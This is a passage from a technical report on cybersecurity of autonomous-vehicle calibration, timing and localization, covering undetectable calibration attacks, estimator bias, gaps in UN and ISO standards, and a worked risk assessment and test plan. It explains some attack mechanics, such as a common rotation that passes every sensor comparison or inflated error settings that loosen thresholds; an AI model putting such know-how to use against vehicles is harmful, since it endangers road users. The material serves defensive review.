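Stored calibration provides the simplest example of an error that no comparison between sensors can reveal. Let Rᵢ be the stored rotation from sensor i to the vehicle. To compare sensors i and j, software uses only their relative rotation, Rᵢ⁻¹Rⱼ. Suppose an attacker turns every sensor's stored direction by the same rotation Q. The relative rotation becomes

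(Q Rᵢ)⁻¹ (Q Rⱼ) = Rᵢ⁻¹ Q⁻¹ Q Rⱼ = Rᵢ⁻¹ Rⱼ

so Q cancels for every pair. A car with ten sensors has 45 pairs, and all 45 comparisons would pass. In Autoware, changing the one entry for the whole sensor kit would be enough.

The car therefore needs a reference outside the set of sensors. The road surface can serve for roll and pitch, and the direction of travel for yaw, as in the FlowCalib detector by Tahiraj and colleagues. *Online Joint Calibration of Steering Offset and Planar LiDAR Extrinsics* (2026) states the underlying constraint as

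T_vehicle · X = X · T_LiDAR

where T_vehicle is the car's movement according to its wheels and steering, T_LiDAR is the LiDAR's own movement according to successive sweeps, and X is the extrinsic calibration. Splitting each transform into a rotation R and a translation t gives, for the translation,

(R_vehicle − I) t_X = R_X t_LiDAR − t_vehicle

When the car drives straight, R_vehicle is the identity matrix I and the left side of the equation is zero. The equation then determines the sensor's yaw but doesn't constrain its position, t_X. When the car turns, the equation also determines the horizontal part of the position, but not the height if the road is flat. *Joint Optimization-based Targetless Extrinsic Calibration for Multiple LiDARs and GNSS-Aided INS* (2025) handles this problem in mining vehicles by supplying the known installation height of the navigation unit. This works, but the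 height is another stored value that an attacker could change.

The reference, T_vehicle, can itself be wrong if the software misjudges the steering angle, and some of that error can end up in X. *Observability Analysis of Joint Steering and Extrinsic Calibration* (2026) reports that some movements, even ones that seem informative for navigation, leave combinations of pose, sensor calibration and steering bias indistinguishable. A motion check should therefore use both straight and curved driving. According to *CaLiV* (2025), current motion-based methods also need long drives and don't give accurate calibration between sensor and vehicle, so they're better suited to finding large errors than to correcting small ones.

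A constant offset in one sensor can disappear in a similar way. Many filters estimate a bias b along with the true value x, so they model the measurement as

z = x + b + noise

When a filter estimates a state x and a sensor bias b from a single sensor that measures x + b, the pair (x + c, b − c) fits the data exactly as well as (x, b) for any constant c. If an attacker adds a constant offset to the sensor's readings, the innovations return to normal, and the data don't determine how much of the offset belongs in the bias. A second source that measures x resolves the ambiguity if it is correct, but if the attacker has corrupted that source instead, the filter assigns a bias to the correct sensor.

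### Where the theory doesn't fit a real car

The classic results assume a linear model, but a car's motion is nonlinear when it turns, and so are its sensors' measurements of angles and distances. A linear approximation is accurate only near the current estimate, and a large attack moves the estimate out of that region. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the s and 2s rules to nonlinear systems and uses them to keep a controller within safe limits. It relaxes the exact observability condition, which general nonlinear systems may not meet. With only the weaker s condition, it is hard to verify in advance that a safe action will always exist.

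The basic recovery rules leave out noise. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) extends them to noisy sensors, but an attacker can then always hide an error about as large as the noise. The chi-square test allows for noise, but only if the noise is Gaussian and S is correct. Real sensor errors often include more large values than a Gaussian distribution predicts, which is why ud din and colleagues set their threshold from data recorded during normal operation. However, a threshold based on driving mostly in clear weather will be wrong for fog.

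S also depends on the expected errors in the configuration files. If someone with maintenance access doubles all of them, the filter's gain doesn't change but every threshold allows an innovation twice as large. The attacker in the drift example could then move the estimate twice as fast without causing more rejections.

The recovery rules also assume that the set of corrupted sensors doesn't change. Fawzi and colleagues justify this by arguing that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state. Their argument is reasonable for an attacker who breaks into a sensor's computer, but less so for one with a transmitter or a laser, who can switch targets quickly. A bigger problem for cars is that one attack can corrupt many sensors. A false grandmaster clock or a false entry for the sensor kit affects every sensor at once, so s jumps from zero to the total number of sensors.

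Tian and colleagues avoid some of these assumptions. Their method requires the noise only to stay within known bounds and allows several sensors to be corrupted together, but it needs some sensors that the attacker can't corrupt. The defender adds test manoeuvres to the normal control commands and uses the trusted sensors to calculate the range of readings that the suspect sensors could give if they were not corrupted.

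In one simulation, an attacker falsified a drone's satellite and LiDAR data, while the defender could trust the inertial sensor and barometer. The chi-square test raised no alarm as the drone left its course. By using test manoeuvres, the defender identified the false satellite data after 1.7 seconds and the false LiDAR data after 4.6 seconds. Under a stronger attack, identifying them took 0.7 and 1.4 seconds respectively.

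This result is consistent with the proof that active monitors have no advantage, because the proof assumes a different attacker. The simulated attacker replaces the real readings with ones calculated from a model of the drone, and these don't include the response to the test manoeuvre. An attacker who adds a slowly growing offset to the real readings would leave that response in place. The trusted sensors would be a weak check on that attack, because they measure velocity and height but not horizontal position, so the range of horizontal positions consistent with their readings widens with time.

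The manoeuvres would also be hard to use on a road. The simulated drone's extra acceleration could reach 2 m/s² in each direction, which would take a car 0.8 metres sideways in 0.9 seconds. Gentle braking and accelerating would be safer, but they mainly test the position along the road. In the simulation the manoeuvres began exactly when the attack did, but a car whose ordinary test raises no alarm would have to run them at regular intervals.

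### What makes a reference independent

All of these results depend on how many sources an attacker can corrupt at once. That number has little to do with how many sensors the vehicle has, because even sensors of different types can depend on the same clock, file or map.

| Two references | What could corrupt both |
|---|---|
| LiDAR map matching and camera lane lines | The calibration entry for the sensor kit, the grandmaster clock or the map |
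| Satellite position and satellite time | One spoofed signal |
| Two LiDARs that use the same map | A false map entry |
| Wheel speed and steering angle | An attacker on the internal network |
| Stored calibration and an online estimate that must stay close to it | The stored value |

To find such links, engineers have to trace each reference back to its physical signal through every clock, calibration value, map, computer and cryptographic key. If two references share anything along these paths, they count as one source for an attack on what they share, but they may still be independent against other attacks. For example, a LiDAR and a camera that share a calibration entry are still a good check against a laser that injects false LiDAR points.

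Software can also make one source depend on another while the car is driving, as when Autoware's map matcher starts its search from the filter's own pose. If a filter learns a sensor's bias by comparing it with a second sensor, it can't then use the corrected value to check the second sensor. The monitor should therefore compare the sources before fusion, using values that haven't been adjusted to fit each other.

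The reference must also measure the right quantity accurately enough. Wheel speeds sent to the monitor over a separate cable may be completely independent of the LiDAR, but they can't reveal a constant position offset. A satellite position can, but its error may be a metre or more and often changes slowly, so averaging a few seconds of readings doesn't help much to detect a 0.8-metre shift. A motion check can detect a yaw calibration error of 0.4 degrees only if its estimate of the car's direction of travel is accurate to better than 0.4 degrees.

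## What do safety and cybersecurity standards already require for these parts?

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to assess how someone might attack a new model before they can sell it in the European Union. The assessment has to include calibration, clocks and position estimates if an attack on them could cause harm. The regulation leaves most decisions about how to protect them to the carmaker.

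UN vehicle regulations are law in the countries that apply them. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but carmakers often use them to meet the law. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, says in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of UN Regulation 155 map closely onto ISO/SAE 21434. It names ISO 24089 as the nearest standard to UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates.

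### Risk assessment under ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434 contains requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electronics, from concept to decommissioning. ISO published the first and current edition in August 2021 (ISO, 2021). In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

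The standard's TARA has seven steps:

1. List the assets, meaning whatever needs protection, and the damage that would follow if each lost a property such as integrity.
2. Describe the threats that could cause this damage.
3. Rate the impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy, from negligible to severe.
4. Work out the paths an attacker could take.
5. Rate how feasible each path is, from very low to high.
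6. Combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

The standard provides no list of assets, so engineers will assess a camera's stored angle or a LiDAR's clock only if they think to include it. One permitted rating method is based on the attacker's access and gives attacks that need physical contact the lowest feasibility, so a false calibration written in a workshop looks like a minor risk. Another method considers the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attack requires. It could rate the same act as easy, because a workshop technician has the tools, the training and access to the car.

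Some of the changes that Krzeszewski lists for the second edition would help with calibration, including guidance for suppliers and for engineers who have only partial information about the vehicle. A camera supplier, for example, often knows the camera's intrinsic calibration but may not know how much the customer's software relies on it. The second edition will still leave external systems to other standards, so it probably won't cover a server that distributes shared maps.

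Two companion documents should arrive sooner. ISO/SAE PAS 8475 defines assurance levels, which determine how rigorous the cybersecurity work on a part needs to be, and ISO/SAE TR 8477 covers testing. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected publication date for both.

### What UN Regulation 155 covers

The current text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) includes a supplement that took effect on 10 January 2025. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026.

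A carmaker first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, which lasts up to three years. For each vehicle type, it must then identify the critical elements and carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment. The assessment must consider how the elements interact, which matters for calibration because a false angle causes harm in the other programs that use it. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections, focusing on the risks rated high. If a carmaker rates an attack on calibration as low risk, the authority may never test the protection against it.

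Annex 5 lists threats that every carmaker has to consider, along with mitigations. The table matches these to the attacks described in earlier sections.

| Attack | Closest threat in Annex 5 | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Changing stored calibration, time offsets or expected errors | Falsified configuration parameters of key functions (25.1) | Access control |
| Changing stored values through the diagnostic port | Diagnostic access used to manipulate vehicle parameters (18.3) | Security controls on external interfaces |
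| Sending false clock messages or replaying old sensor data on the internal network | Malicious internal messages (11.1) | Carmakers "should" consider ways to detect them |
| Spoofing the satellite position | Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation messages (4.1) | Checks that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| Falsifying the vehicle's speed or direction | Falsified driving data (20.4) | Access control |
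| Disturbing a sensor from outside | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors (16.3) | Security controls on systems with remote access |
| Replacing a sensor or manipulating what it measures | Physical manipulation (32.1) | Measures to prevent and detect unauthorized access |

The entry on configuration parameters gives brake data and the airbag deployment threshold as examples. It doesn't mention sensor angles, but the list isn't exhaustive, and a camera's angle is clearly a parameter of a key function in a self-driving car. Access control addresses unauthorized changes to the file, but not a false workshop calibration or a biased online estimator.

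Some of the other mitigations fit their threats poorly. Controls on remote access don't stop a laser from adding false points to a LiDAR sweep, because the attacker doesn't need to log in. Checking that satellite messages are authentic stops forgeries but not the replay of genuine signals. The wording on false clock messages is weaker than for most other threats. Carmakers only "should" consider detecting them, whereas the vehicle "shall" check the messages it receives from outside.

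A carmaker must still protect the car despite these weaknesses. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient for a risk, the carmaker has to use another appropriate one. It also has to consider relevant risks that the annex omits. In practice, though, a carmaker can overlook an attack that isn't on the list, and an approval authority may overlook it too.

For manipulated sensors or transmitted data, UNECE also suggests comparing data from different sources. This is a sensible defense against one false source, but the annex doesn't require the sources to be independent. A carmaker could follow the suggestion and still compare sensors that all depend on the same false entry for the sensor kit.

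Annex 5 covers object detectors no better than calibration or positioning. It has no entry for misleading a learned model, for example with a patch on a road sign, or for placing objects at the roadside to bias a map or an online calibration. The annex does include physical attacks on what a sensor measures, such as using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. It is less clear whether a roadside object counts as what the regulation calls a "cyber threat" to an electronic component.

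The regulation applies until the last vehicle of a type leaves the road, which matters because stored values can stay wrong for years. Carmakers must monitor for attacks, report to the authority at least once a year and provide data for investigators to analyse attacks. The regulation doesn't specify which data, so a carmaker might keep network logs but not the history of calibration values that investigators would need.

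Governments are discussing amendments. The tracking service GlobalAutoRegs lists a British proposal to approve components separately from vehicles, with a further approval for installing them. The installation approval would matter for extrinsic calibration, which doesn't exist until someone mounts the sensor. Britain also argues that the regulation covers risks from a carmaker's suppliers but not from its customers that operate automated vehicles. If a robotaxi operator also services its cars, its staff may recalibrate the sensors.

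Germany has also asked what happens to duties that continue after production if the manufacturer goes out of business. This would be a problem for a car that accepts only calibration files signed by its manufacturer, because nobody could sign a new file after a repair.

### Updates, workshop calibration and learned values

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version, including a change of configuration parameters. New default calibration values that a carmaker sends out with a software release therefore fall under the regulation. It covers updates by cable as well as over the air, according to itemis' *UNECE R156*. The carmaker has to protect the update package against tampering.

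Workshop calibration seems to fall outside the definition of an update. A technician who replaces a camera measures its angle and stores the result, but the car receives no update package and its software version doesn't change. The same applies to a steering offset or camera angle that the car learns on the road. A new version of the program that learns these values is an update, but the values it later saves apparently are not. This is an interpretation, and an approval authority could take a broader view.

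ISO 24089 also deals mainly with preparing and delivering update packages, so neither text seems to set rules for accepting a learned value, such as how much evidence the car needs or how far the value may move from its factory setting. An attack on these values still falls under Regulation 155, so the carmaker has to assess it as a cybersecurity risk.

Regulation 156 also uses an identification number for software that affects a vehicle's approval. The manufacturer must know which software versions each number covers. Two cars with the same number normally have different calibration values because their sensors sit at slightly different angles. Checking the number would therefore confirm that a car has the approved software, but it would not reveal that someone had changed its LiDAR's yaw angle by one degree.

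If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state. This helps when an installation stops halfway, but a false calibration file can install without errors, so it wouldn't necessarily count as a failed update.

### Safety standards and accidental errors

ISO 26262 is the main standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. itemis' *ISO/SAE 21434* explains that ISO 26262 protects people from malfunctions, whereas the standard ISO/SAE 21434 protects the system from attacks. Annex C of ISO 26262 Part 6 deals with configuration and calibration data, but it uses "calibration data" much more broadly than the rest of this discussion does, to include software parameters such as an engine's idle speed or a country code. A camera's focal length and a LiDAR's mounting angle also count, as does a filter's expected error if engineers can set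 it after building the software.

The annex requires developers to detect unintended changes to safety-related calibration data. It lists plausibility checks, redundant storage and error-detecting codes as ways to do this. An error-detecting code is a short number calculated from the stored data. If a memory fault changes the data, the software calculates a different number and detects that it doesn't match the original.

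These methods are much weaker against an attacker than against a memory fault. Anyone who can rewrite the file can usually recalculate its error-detecting code, because the calculation needs no secret key. An attacker with access to both copies of a redundantly stored value can change both. A plausibility check that allows yaw angles within two degrees of the design value would pass a one-degree error, which is enough to use up the lane margin at 50 metres.

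Error-detecting codes and duplicate copies can also preserve a value that was wrong from the start. If a workshop stores the result of a bad calibration, the code will match and both copies will agree. ISO 26262 still makes attacks harder in some cases, but a carmaker can't count these checks as protection against tampering unless it adds a signature or keyed code.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. For example, a map matcher might lose its position in open country, or an online calibration method might drift in a forest. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, but its analysis is still useful to security engineers because it identifies places where localization performs badly, which are also good places to attack it.

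ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, in addition to the standards that cover vehicle electronics in general. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full standard. It applies to object detectors and would also apply to a neural network that estimates calibration. A calibration file or an ordinary Kalman filter contains no AI, so the specification would apply to them mainly as sources of data for an AI system.

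UL 4600, a voluntary American standard, applies to the autonomous vehicle as a whole. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It doesn't set a maximum calibration or clock error, but a good assessor could still use it to expose a shared weakness. For example, if a developer argues that its planner and emergency braking system fail independently, the assessor can ask whether both load the same calibration file.

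### What the clock protocols provide

Since its 2019 edition, IEEE 1588, the standard that defines PTP, has included an optional method for authenticating messages with a keyed code. A network can comply with the standard without using this method.

IEEE 802.1AS, which defines gPTP, has no built-in authentication. A carmaker can add protection underneath it with MACsec, a separate standard that authenticates and can encrypt Ethernet traffic between neighbouring devices. This keeps an unauthorized device from inserting messages on a cable. But because MACsec protects one link at a time, a compromised switch between the grandmaster and a sensor could still send false times.

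AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that publishes common software specifications, has its own method for authenticating time messages. Its time software can also report a jump in the time larger than a set limit, but a gradual shift would not trigger that report.

None of these authentication methods detects an attack that only delays messages. IEEE 1588's security guidance recommends monitoring and redundant clocks and network paths, which can help. Under 802.1AS, a device also stops synchronizing over a link if its measured delay exceeds a limit, but an attacker can get around this by delaying only the messages that carry the time.

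Regulation 155 doesn't require any of these protocols or set a maximum clock error. Its Annex 5 doesn't mention clocks or synchronization. An attack like Chronos, which delays perception by taking up processor time, only loosely matches the annex's entry on denial of service, because the examples there are floods of messages.

### Rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum voted for two sets of rules on automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous systems. One is GTR No. 26, a Global Technical Regulation that each country has to bring into its own law. The other is UN Regulation 185, which will let countries recognize one another's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and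 it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and reporting from the road than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft GTR that requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, without prescribing a technology or a numerical limit. A car that detects every pedestrian but places them two metres from their true positions can't respond properly, so the safety case should include calibration, timing and localization as well as object detection.

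It is not yet clear how closely an approval authority will examine these parts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes draft guidance on how systems should perform in normal, critical and failure situations, but the guidance adds no obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain has pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching instructions for assessing them.

Reporting from the road may also miss corrupted values. The European Commission tested indicators that could warn of danger before a crash, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. But a car whose clock is wrong can miscalculate time to collision. In the earlier example, a timestamp error made an approach speed of 30 metres per second look like 20. At a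 distance of 60 metres, the car would report three seconds to collision when it had two.

Some proposals for the next phase of UN work focus on AI. Japan wants to consider specific requirements for end-to-end models, partly because the cause of an accident is hard to find when one model does all the driving. The Netherlands proposes a management system for AI that would cover training data, testing and changes to models. These proposals would strengthen the review of learned models, and could also strengthen the review of calibration if regulators treat it as part of a model's input data.

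*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for approving driverless vehicles. A 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex adds a separate annex of technical specifications for automated valet parking. Localization deserves particular attention in valet parking because a car in an underground car park has no satellite signal to check its position against.

The United States has no equivalent of Regulation 155's approval process, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the global regulation can take effect in the United States only through a national process, and that a country that can't adopt it has to explain why. In voluntary cybersecurity advice published in 2022, NHTSA asks manufacturers to consider satellite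 spoofing and interference with cameras, radar and LiDAR.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and will take comments until at least July 2027. The possible chapters include safety cases and fleet maintenance, but none has cybersecurity in its title. The agency also collects reports of incidents involving automated driving and Level 2 systems, and in 2026 it sought to renew this scheme for three years with simpler reporting. These reports can show that a car hit something, but identifying a false calibration as the cause would require data from inside the car.

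### Legal duties and companies' own choices

Individual companies chose to add much of the protection described in earlier sections, such as NVIDIA's and comma.ai's checks on learned values. Regulation 155 doesn't require these measures by name. A carmaker could adopt them to address a risk it has identified, or choose another measure that the approval authority considers appropriate.

A company that says it follows ISO/SAE 21434 may be describing only its engineering process, whereas an approval under Regulation 155 means that an authority has checked the risk assessment and tested some of the protections. Outsiders usually can't see the assessment, because the regulation lets authorities keep manufacturers' technical information confidential. A buyer can therefore learn that a car has approval without learning whether anyone considered an attack on its LiDAR's yaw angle.

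### Coverage of each part

The table lists each text's requirements. "Gap" marks an attack that Annex 5 of Regulation 155 doesn't list, or stored values that seem to fall outside the rules on updates. In both cases, carmakers still have a general duty under Regulation 155 to assess relevant risks.

| Text | Calibration | Time | State estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Risk assessment if engineers list it as an asset | Same | Same | Same |
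| UN Regulation 155, Annex 5 | Protection of configuration parameters. Gap: biased online calibration | Detection of malicious internal messages. Gap: clock errors and delays | Protection against satellite spoofing and false driving data. Gap: misleading a map matcher | Protection against sensor interference. Gap: misleading a learned model |
| UN Regulation 156 and ISO 24089 | Secure delivery of values in an update. Gap: workshop and learned values | Secure delivery of clock software and settings | Secure delivery of filter software and settings. Gap: learned values | Secure delivery of new models |
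| ISO 26262 | Detection of accidental changes to stored values | Control of hardware and software faults | Control of hardware and software faults | Control of hardware and software faults |
| ISO 21448 | Analysis of performance limits, excluding attacks | Same | Same | Same |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Applies to AI that estimates calibration | Applies to AI that uses the data | Applies to AI that estimates position or motion | Applies directly |
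| UL 4600 | Evidence in the safety case | Same | Same | Same |
| IEEE 1588, IEEE 802.1AS and AUTOSAR | Not their subject | Optional authentication and some limits on delays or jumps | Not their subject | Not their subject |
| UN automated driving rules | Evidence in the safety case where safe driving depends on it | Same | Same | A stated duty to detect and respond to relevant objects and events |

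## How would a security review of these parts differ from one of an object detector?

Security researchers usually test an object detector by altering its input and counting its mistakes. This works for errors that last only as long as the altered input. A false calibration value can be stored during one drive and cause a crash on a later one, so a review has to follow the vehicle across drives and include the people and programs that can change its stored data.

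### How researchers test detectors now

Most tests of an object detector start with an adversarial input, a change to an image or LiDAR sweep calculated to make the detector miss an object, mislabel it or detect one that isn't there. Researchers run the attack on many recorded frames and measure robustness with a score such as the fall in mAP or the share of frames in which the attack succeeds. In a physical test, they print the pattern or build the object and record it with real sensors. A pattern designed for one viewpoint often fails from another, so researchers optimize it over a range of distances, angles and lighting conditions, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

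Few studies include a system-level trial, in which complete driving software controls a real or simulated car and researchers observe what the car does. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 63 attacks and defences, nearly all from 2017 to 2021. About 90% included a test of the component alone, but only 25% included a system-level trial, and for camera object detection the figure was 7.4%. The researchers then ran attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the detector's results often contradicted the car's behaviour. For instance, a detector that misses a distant sign may still detect it in time for the car to stop.

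*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found real-world tests in only 15. None of the 48 studied damage that builds up gradually, and the paper lists slow corruption of LiDAR calibration as a subject for future work. A security review of calibration that copied current detector tests would therefore have a large gap, because it would not test for gradual corruption.

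### What a reviewer has to test instead

The table compares typical reviews. Ownership varies between companies.

| | Object detector | Calibration | Clocks | State estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of test | A frame or short clip | A series of drives, with restarts and a workshop visit | A drive, including start-up and loss of the grandmaster | Several minutes of driving on varied roads |
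| Attacker access | Mostly objects and signals outside the vehicle | Workshop, update or internal network, and the surroundings if the car calibrates online | Mostly the internal network | Mostly signals and objects outside the vehicle |
| Measure of harm | Missed, false or misplaced objects | Angle and position errors, and how far they shift objects | Difference between stamped and true capture time | Distance between estimated and true position |
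| Recovery | The next correct frame | A new calibration or a correct older file | Synchronization with a correct clock | Correct measurements that the filter accepts, or a restart |
| Usual owner | Perception team | Sensor supplier, carmaker and workshop | Network team and computer supplier | Localization team and map supplier |

Every car with the same software version has the same detector, so a test of one copy applies to the whole fleet. Calibration values differ from car to car and can change after each repair, so a reviewer has to test the process a car uses to accept new values rather than approve the values once.

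A stored value can easily be missed in a review when different teams are responsible for the programs that handle it. A perception team may receive LiDAR points that another program has already converted to the vehicle's coordinates, and never handle the rotation used to convert them. A workshop can change that rotation without the team knowing. The review should therefore start with an inventory of stored values that lists who can write each one and which programs use it. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, recommend similar inventories of cryptographic keys and security decisions because they cost little compared with specialist laboratory tests.

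### A worked risk assessment for one stored rotation

Suppose a robotaxi stores the rotation from its LiDAR to the vehicle body and updates it through online calibration. The asset in this TARA is the integrity of that rotation. The ratings below are illustrative, because real ones would depend on the car.

**Damage scenario.** A car has broken down on a motorway, 0.6 metres to the left of its lane's centre. A robotaxi approaches in the same lane at 30 metres per second, with a one-degree yaw error that makes objects appear further left than they are. If its software assigns each car to a lane by the car's centre, it places the broken-down car in the neighbouring lane until the robotaxi is 66 metres away. Braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes 64 metres, not counting reaction time, so the robotaxi probably hits the car.

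**Impact.** A collision at motorway speed can kill people, so the safety impact is severe. The operational and financial impacts are smaller, and the privacy impact is negligible.

**Feasibility.** The next table uses the example point values from ISO/SAE 21434, which Breier and Hou list. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

| Attack path | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
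|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A workshop technician stores a false angle | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 | Medium |
| A remote attacker breaks into a vehicle computer and changes the file | 17 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 26 | Very low |
| An attacker biases online calibration from the roadside | 19 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 47 | Very low |

According to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025), the standard's example gives the highest risk, 5, to a severe impact with high feasibility, and the risk falls as either rating falls. On this scale, the workshop path has a risk of 4 and the other two paths have a risk of 2. When several paths lead to the same threat, the example uses the most feasible one, so the overall risk is 4.

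Small changes in judgement alter these results. The workshop path has the lowest score that still counts as medium. If the assessor treats the calibration tool as standard equipment, because every authorized workshop has one, its total falls to 10 and its risk rises to 5. The remote path would change even more if someone published a working attack. Someone repeating it might need only a week and moderate skill, for a total of 4 points and a risk of 5. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou recommend rating the effort needed to repeat the attack, since a car can be in service for well over a decade.

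The standard's method based on access alone would reverse the order of the two paths, giving the workshop path a risk of 2 and the remote path a risk of 5. Two teams could therefore both follow the standard and disagree about which attack to prevent first.

The rating for the roadside path is the least reliable, because nobody has published such an attack and its cost is a guess. Breier and Hou also exclude sensor spoofing from their reference values and say it needs its own interpretation of feasibility.

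Their closest example to a false calibration is an owner who changes a car's stored speed-limiter setting by disturbing the chip that checks a password. The method based on access alone rates this risk at 1, but they rate it at 4 because the owner has unlimited time with the car and researchers have published a fault attack on a comparable chip.

Signing the calibration file protects against the remote attacker if the key is not in the car, but not against an authorized technician. For the workshop path, the car can compare the LiDAR's angle with its direction of travel after every calibration. If this check reliably limited the yaw error to 0.4 degrees, the robotaxi would place the broken-down car in the correct lane from 165 metres away, with ample room to stop. Storing a false angle would be as easy as before but would do less harm. If the assessor then lowered the impact to moderate,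 the risk would fall from 4 to 2. For the roadside path, the car should apply the same limit to how far learned values can move from a signed baseline.

The assessor should not lower any rating just because a check is documented. Breier and Hou give a hardware protection no credit until there is evidence that it works, and they don't accept a description of its design as evidence. The same rule makes sense for calibration checks, and a test on the vehicle can supply the evidence.

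### A test plan for the stored rotation

The tests should use production software, on a closed track or in a simulator. The tester adds yaw errors of 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees to the stored rotation, once in full at the start of a drive and once gradually. A gradual error might grow by 0.05 degrees per 20-kilometre drive, taking 40 drives, or 800 kilometres, to reach 2 degrees. Most of the gradual tests would therefore have to use simulated or recorded drives. Recordings can show when the software detects an error, but testing the car's response requires a simulator or track.

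Each test should be run on the LiDAR's own angle and again on the entry for the whole sensor kit. Checks that compare the LiDAR with a camera can detect only an error in the LiDAR's own angle. The tester should also record detection and correction separately. Tahiraj and colleagues limited their camera–LiDAR check to detection because they found existing online calibration methods too demanding to run in real time. A car that used their check could therefore detect a wrong angle but not correct it.

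The limits in the next table are illustrative. The second column uses the broken-down car scenario, in which the robotaxi is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs at least 64 metres to avoid the car.

| Yaw error | Distance at which the car appears in the correct lane | Longest drive before detection | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5° | 132 m | 20 km | Stop saving learned values and arrange a service |
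| 1° | 66 m | 1 km | Slow down and leave the motorway |
| 2° | 33 m | 200 m | Stop in a safe place |

When a slowly growing error reaches the listed size, the tester holds it there and measures how far the car travels from that point. Distance is a better measure than time because it shows how far the car drives with a false angle. While a check averages five seconds of data, a car at motorway speed travels 150 metres, which is most of the limit for a two-degree error.

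The car's response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself, because an alarm that only writes to a log would not prevent the collision in the example. With a one-degree error, slowing to 20 metres per second would prevent it, since the car could then stop in about 49 metres, including the distance travelled during a one-second reaction time.

The plan also needs drives with correct calibration, to count false alarms. Without them, a detector that raised an alarm on every drive would get a perfect score. Even if the car detects a one-degree error in all of 30 independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Thirty trials on the same road would be weaker evidence, because the scene affects how well a check works.

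After each detection, the tester restarts the car and measures the angle it is using. If the error is gone, it was only in the running program's memory. If it is still there, the car has reloaded it from storage, and the tester tries rolling back to an earlier saved value. After a slow attack, even a value saved ten drives earlier may be wrong. The tester then drives the car with the restored value to check whether online calibration introduces the same error again.

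After the tests with fixed error sizes, a tester who knows how the checks work looks for the largest error they miss, including errors in pitch, and finds out how it affects the car's driving. Detector reviews often omit this step too. Only three of the eight papers on defences in the survey by Shen, Wang and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

The same plan works for the other parts with different quantities. A tester might shift a LiDAR's clock by 10, 50 and 100 milliseconds, or the estimated position by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres. A restart should clear most position errors, but it won't clear a false camera time offset in a configuration file.

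### Would the attacker do something worse?

Some engineers would spend less on these parts because many of the attacks need a foothold in the vehicle, and an attacker with a foothold could do something worse. Published risk ratings partly support this view. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) rated attacks on cameras and their software using criteria from ISO/SAE 21434. It rated the impact of delaying camera-based perception as major but gave the attack the lowest risk, 1 out of 5, because it needs specialized skills. More generally, it found that attacks on the later stages of the software tend to do more damage but are often less feasible, particularly when the attacker has to break in first.

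According to Breier and Hou, an easier attack makes another irrelevant if and only if it can cause all the same damage and requires no more time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity or equipment. They call this dominance.

A technician who wants to harm the passengers of one car could cut a brake hose, which can also kill and takes no more skill than storing a false LiDAR angle. For a single car, the argument for spending less review effort on false angles is therefore persuasive. It fails for a corrupted calibration tool that gives false angles to every car a workshop services, because cutting a brake hose sabotages only one car.

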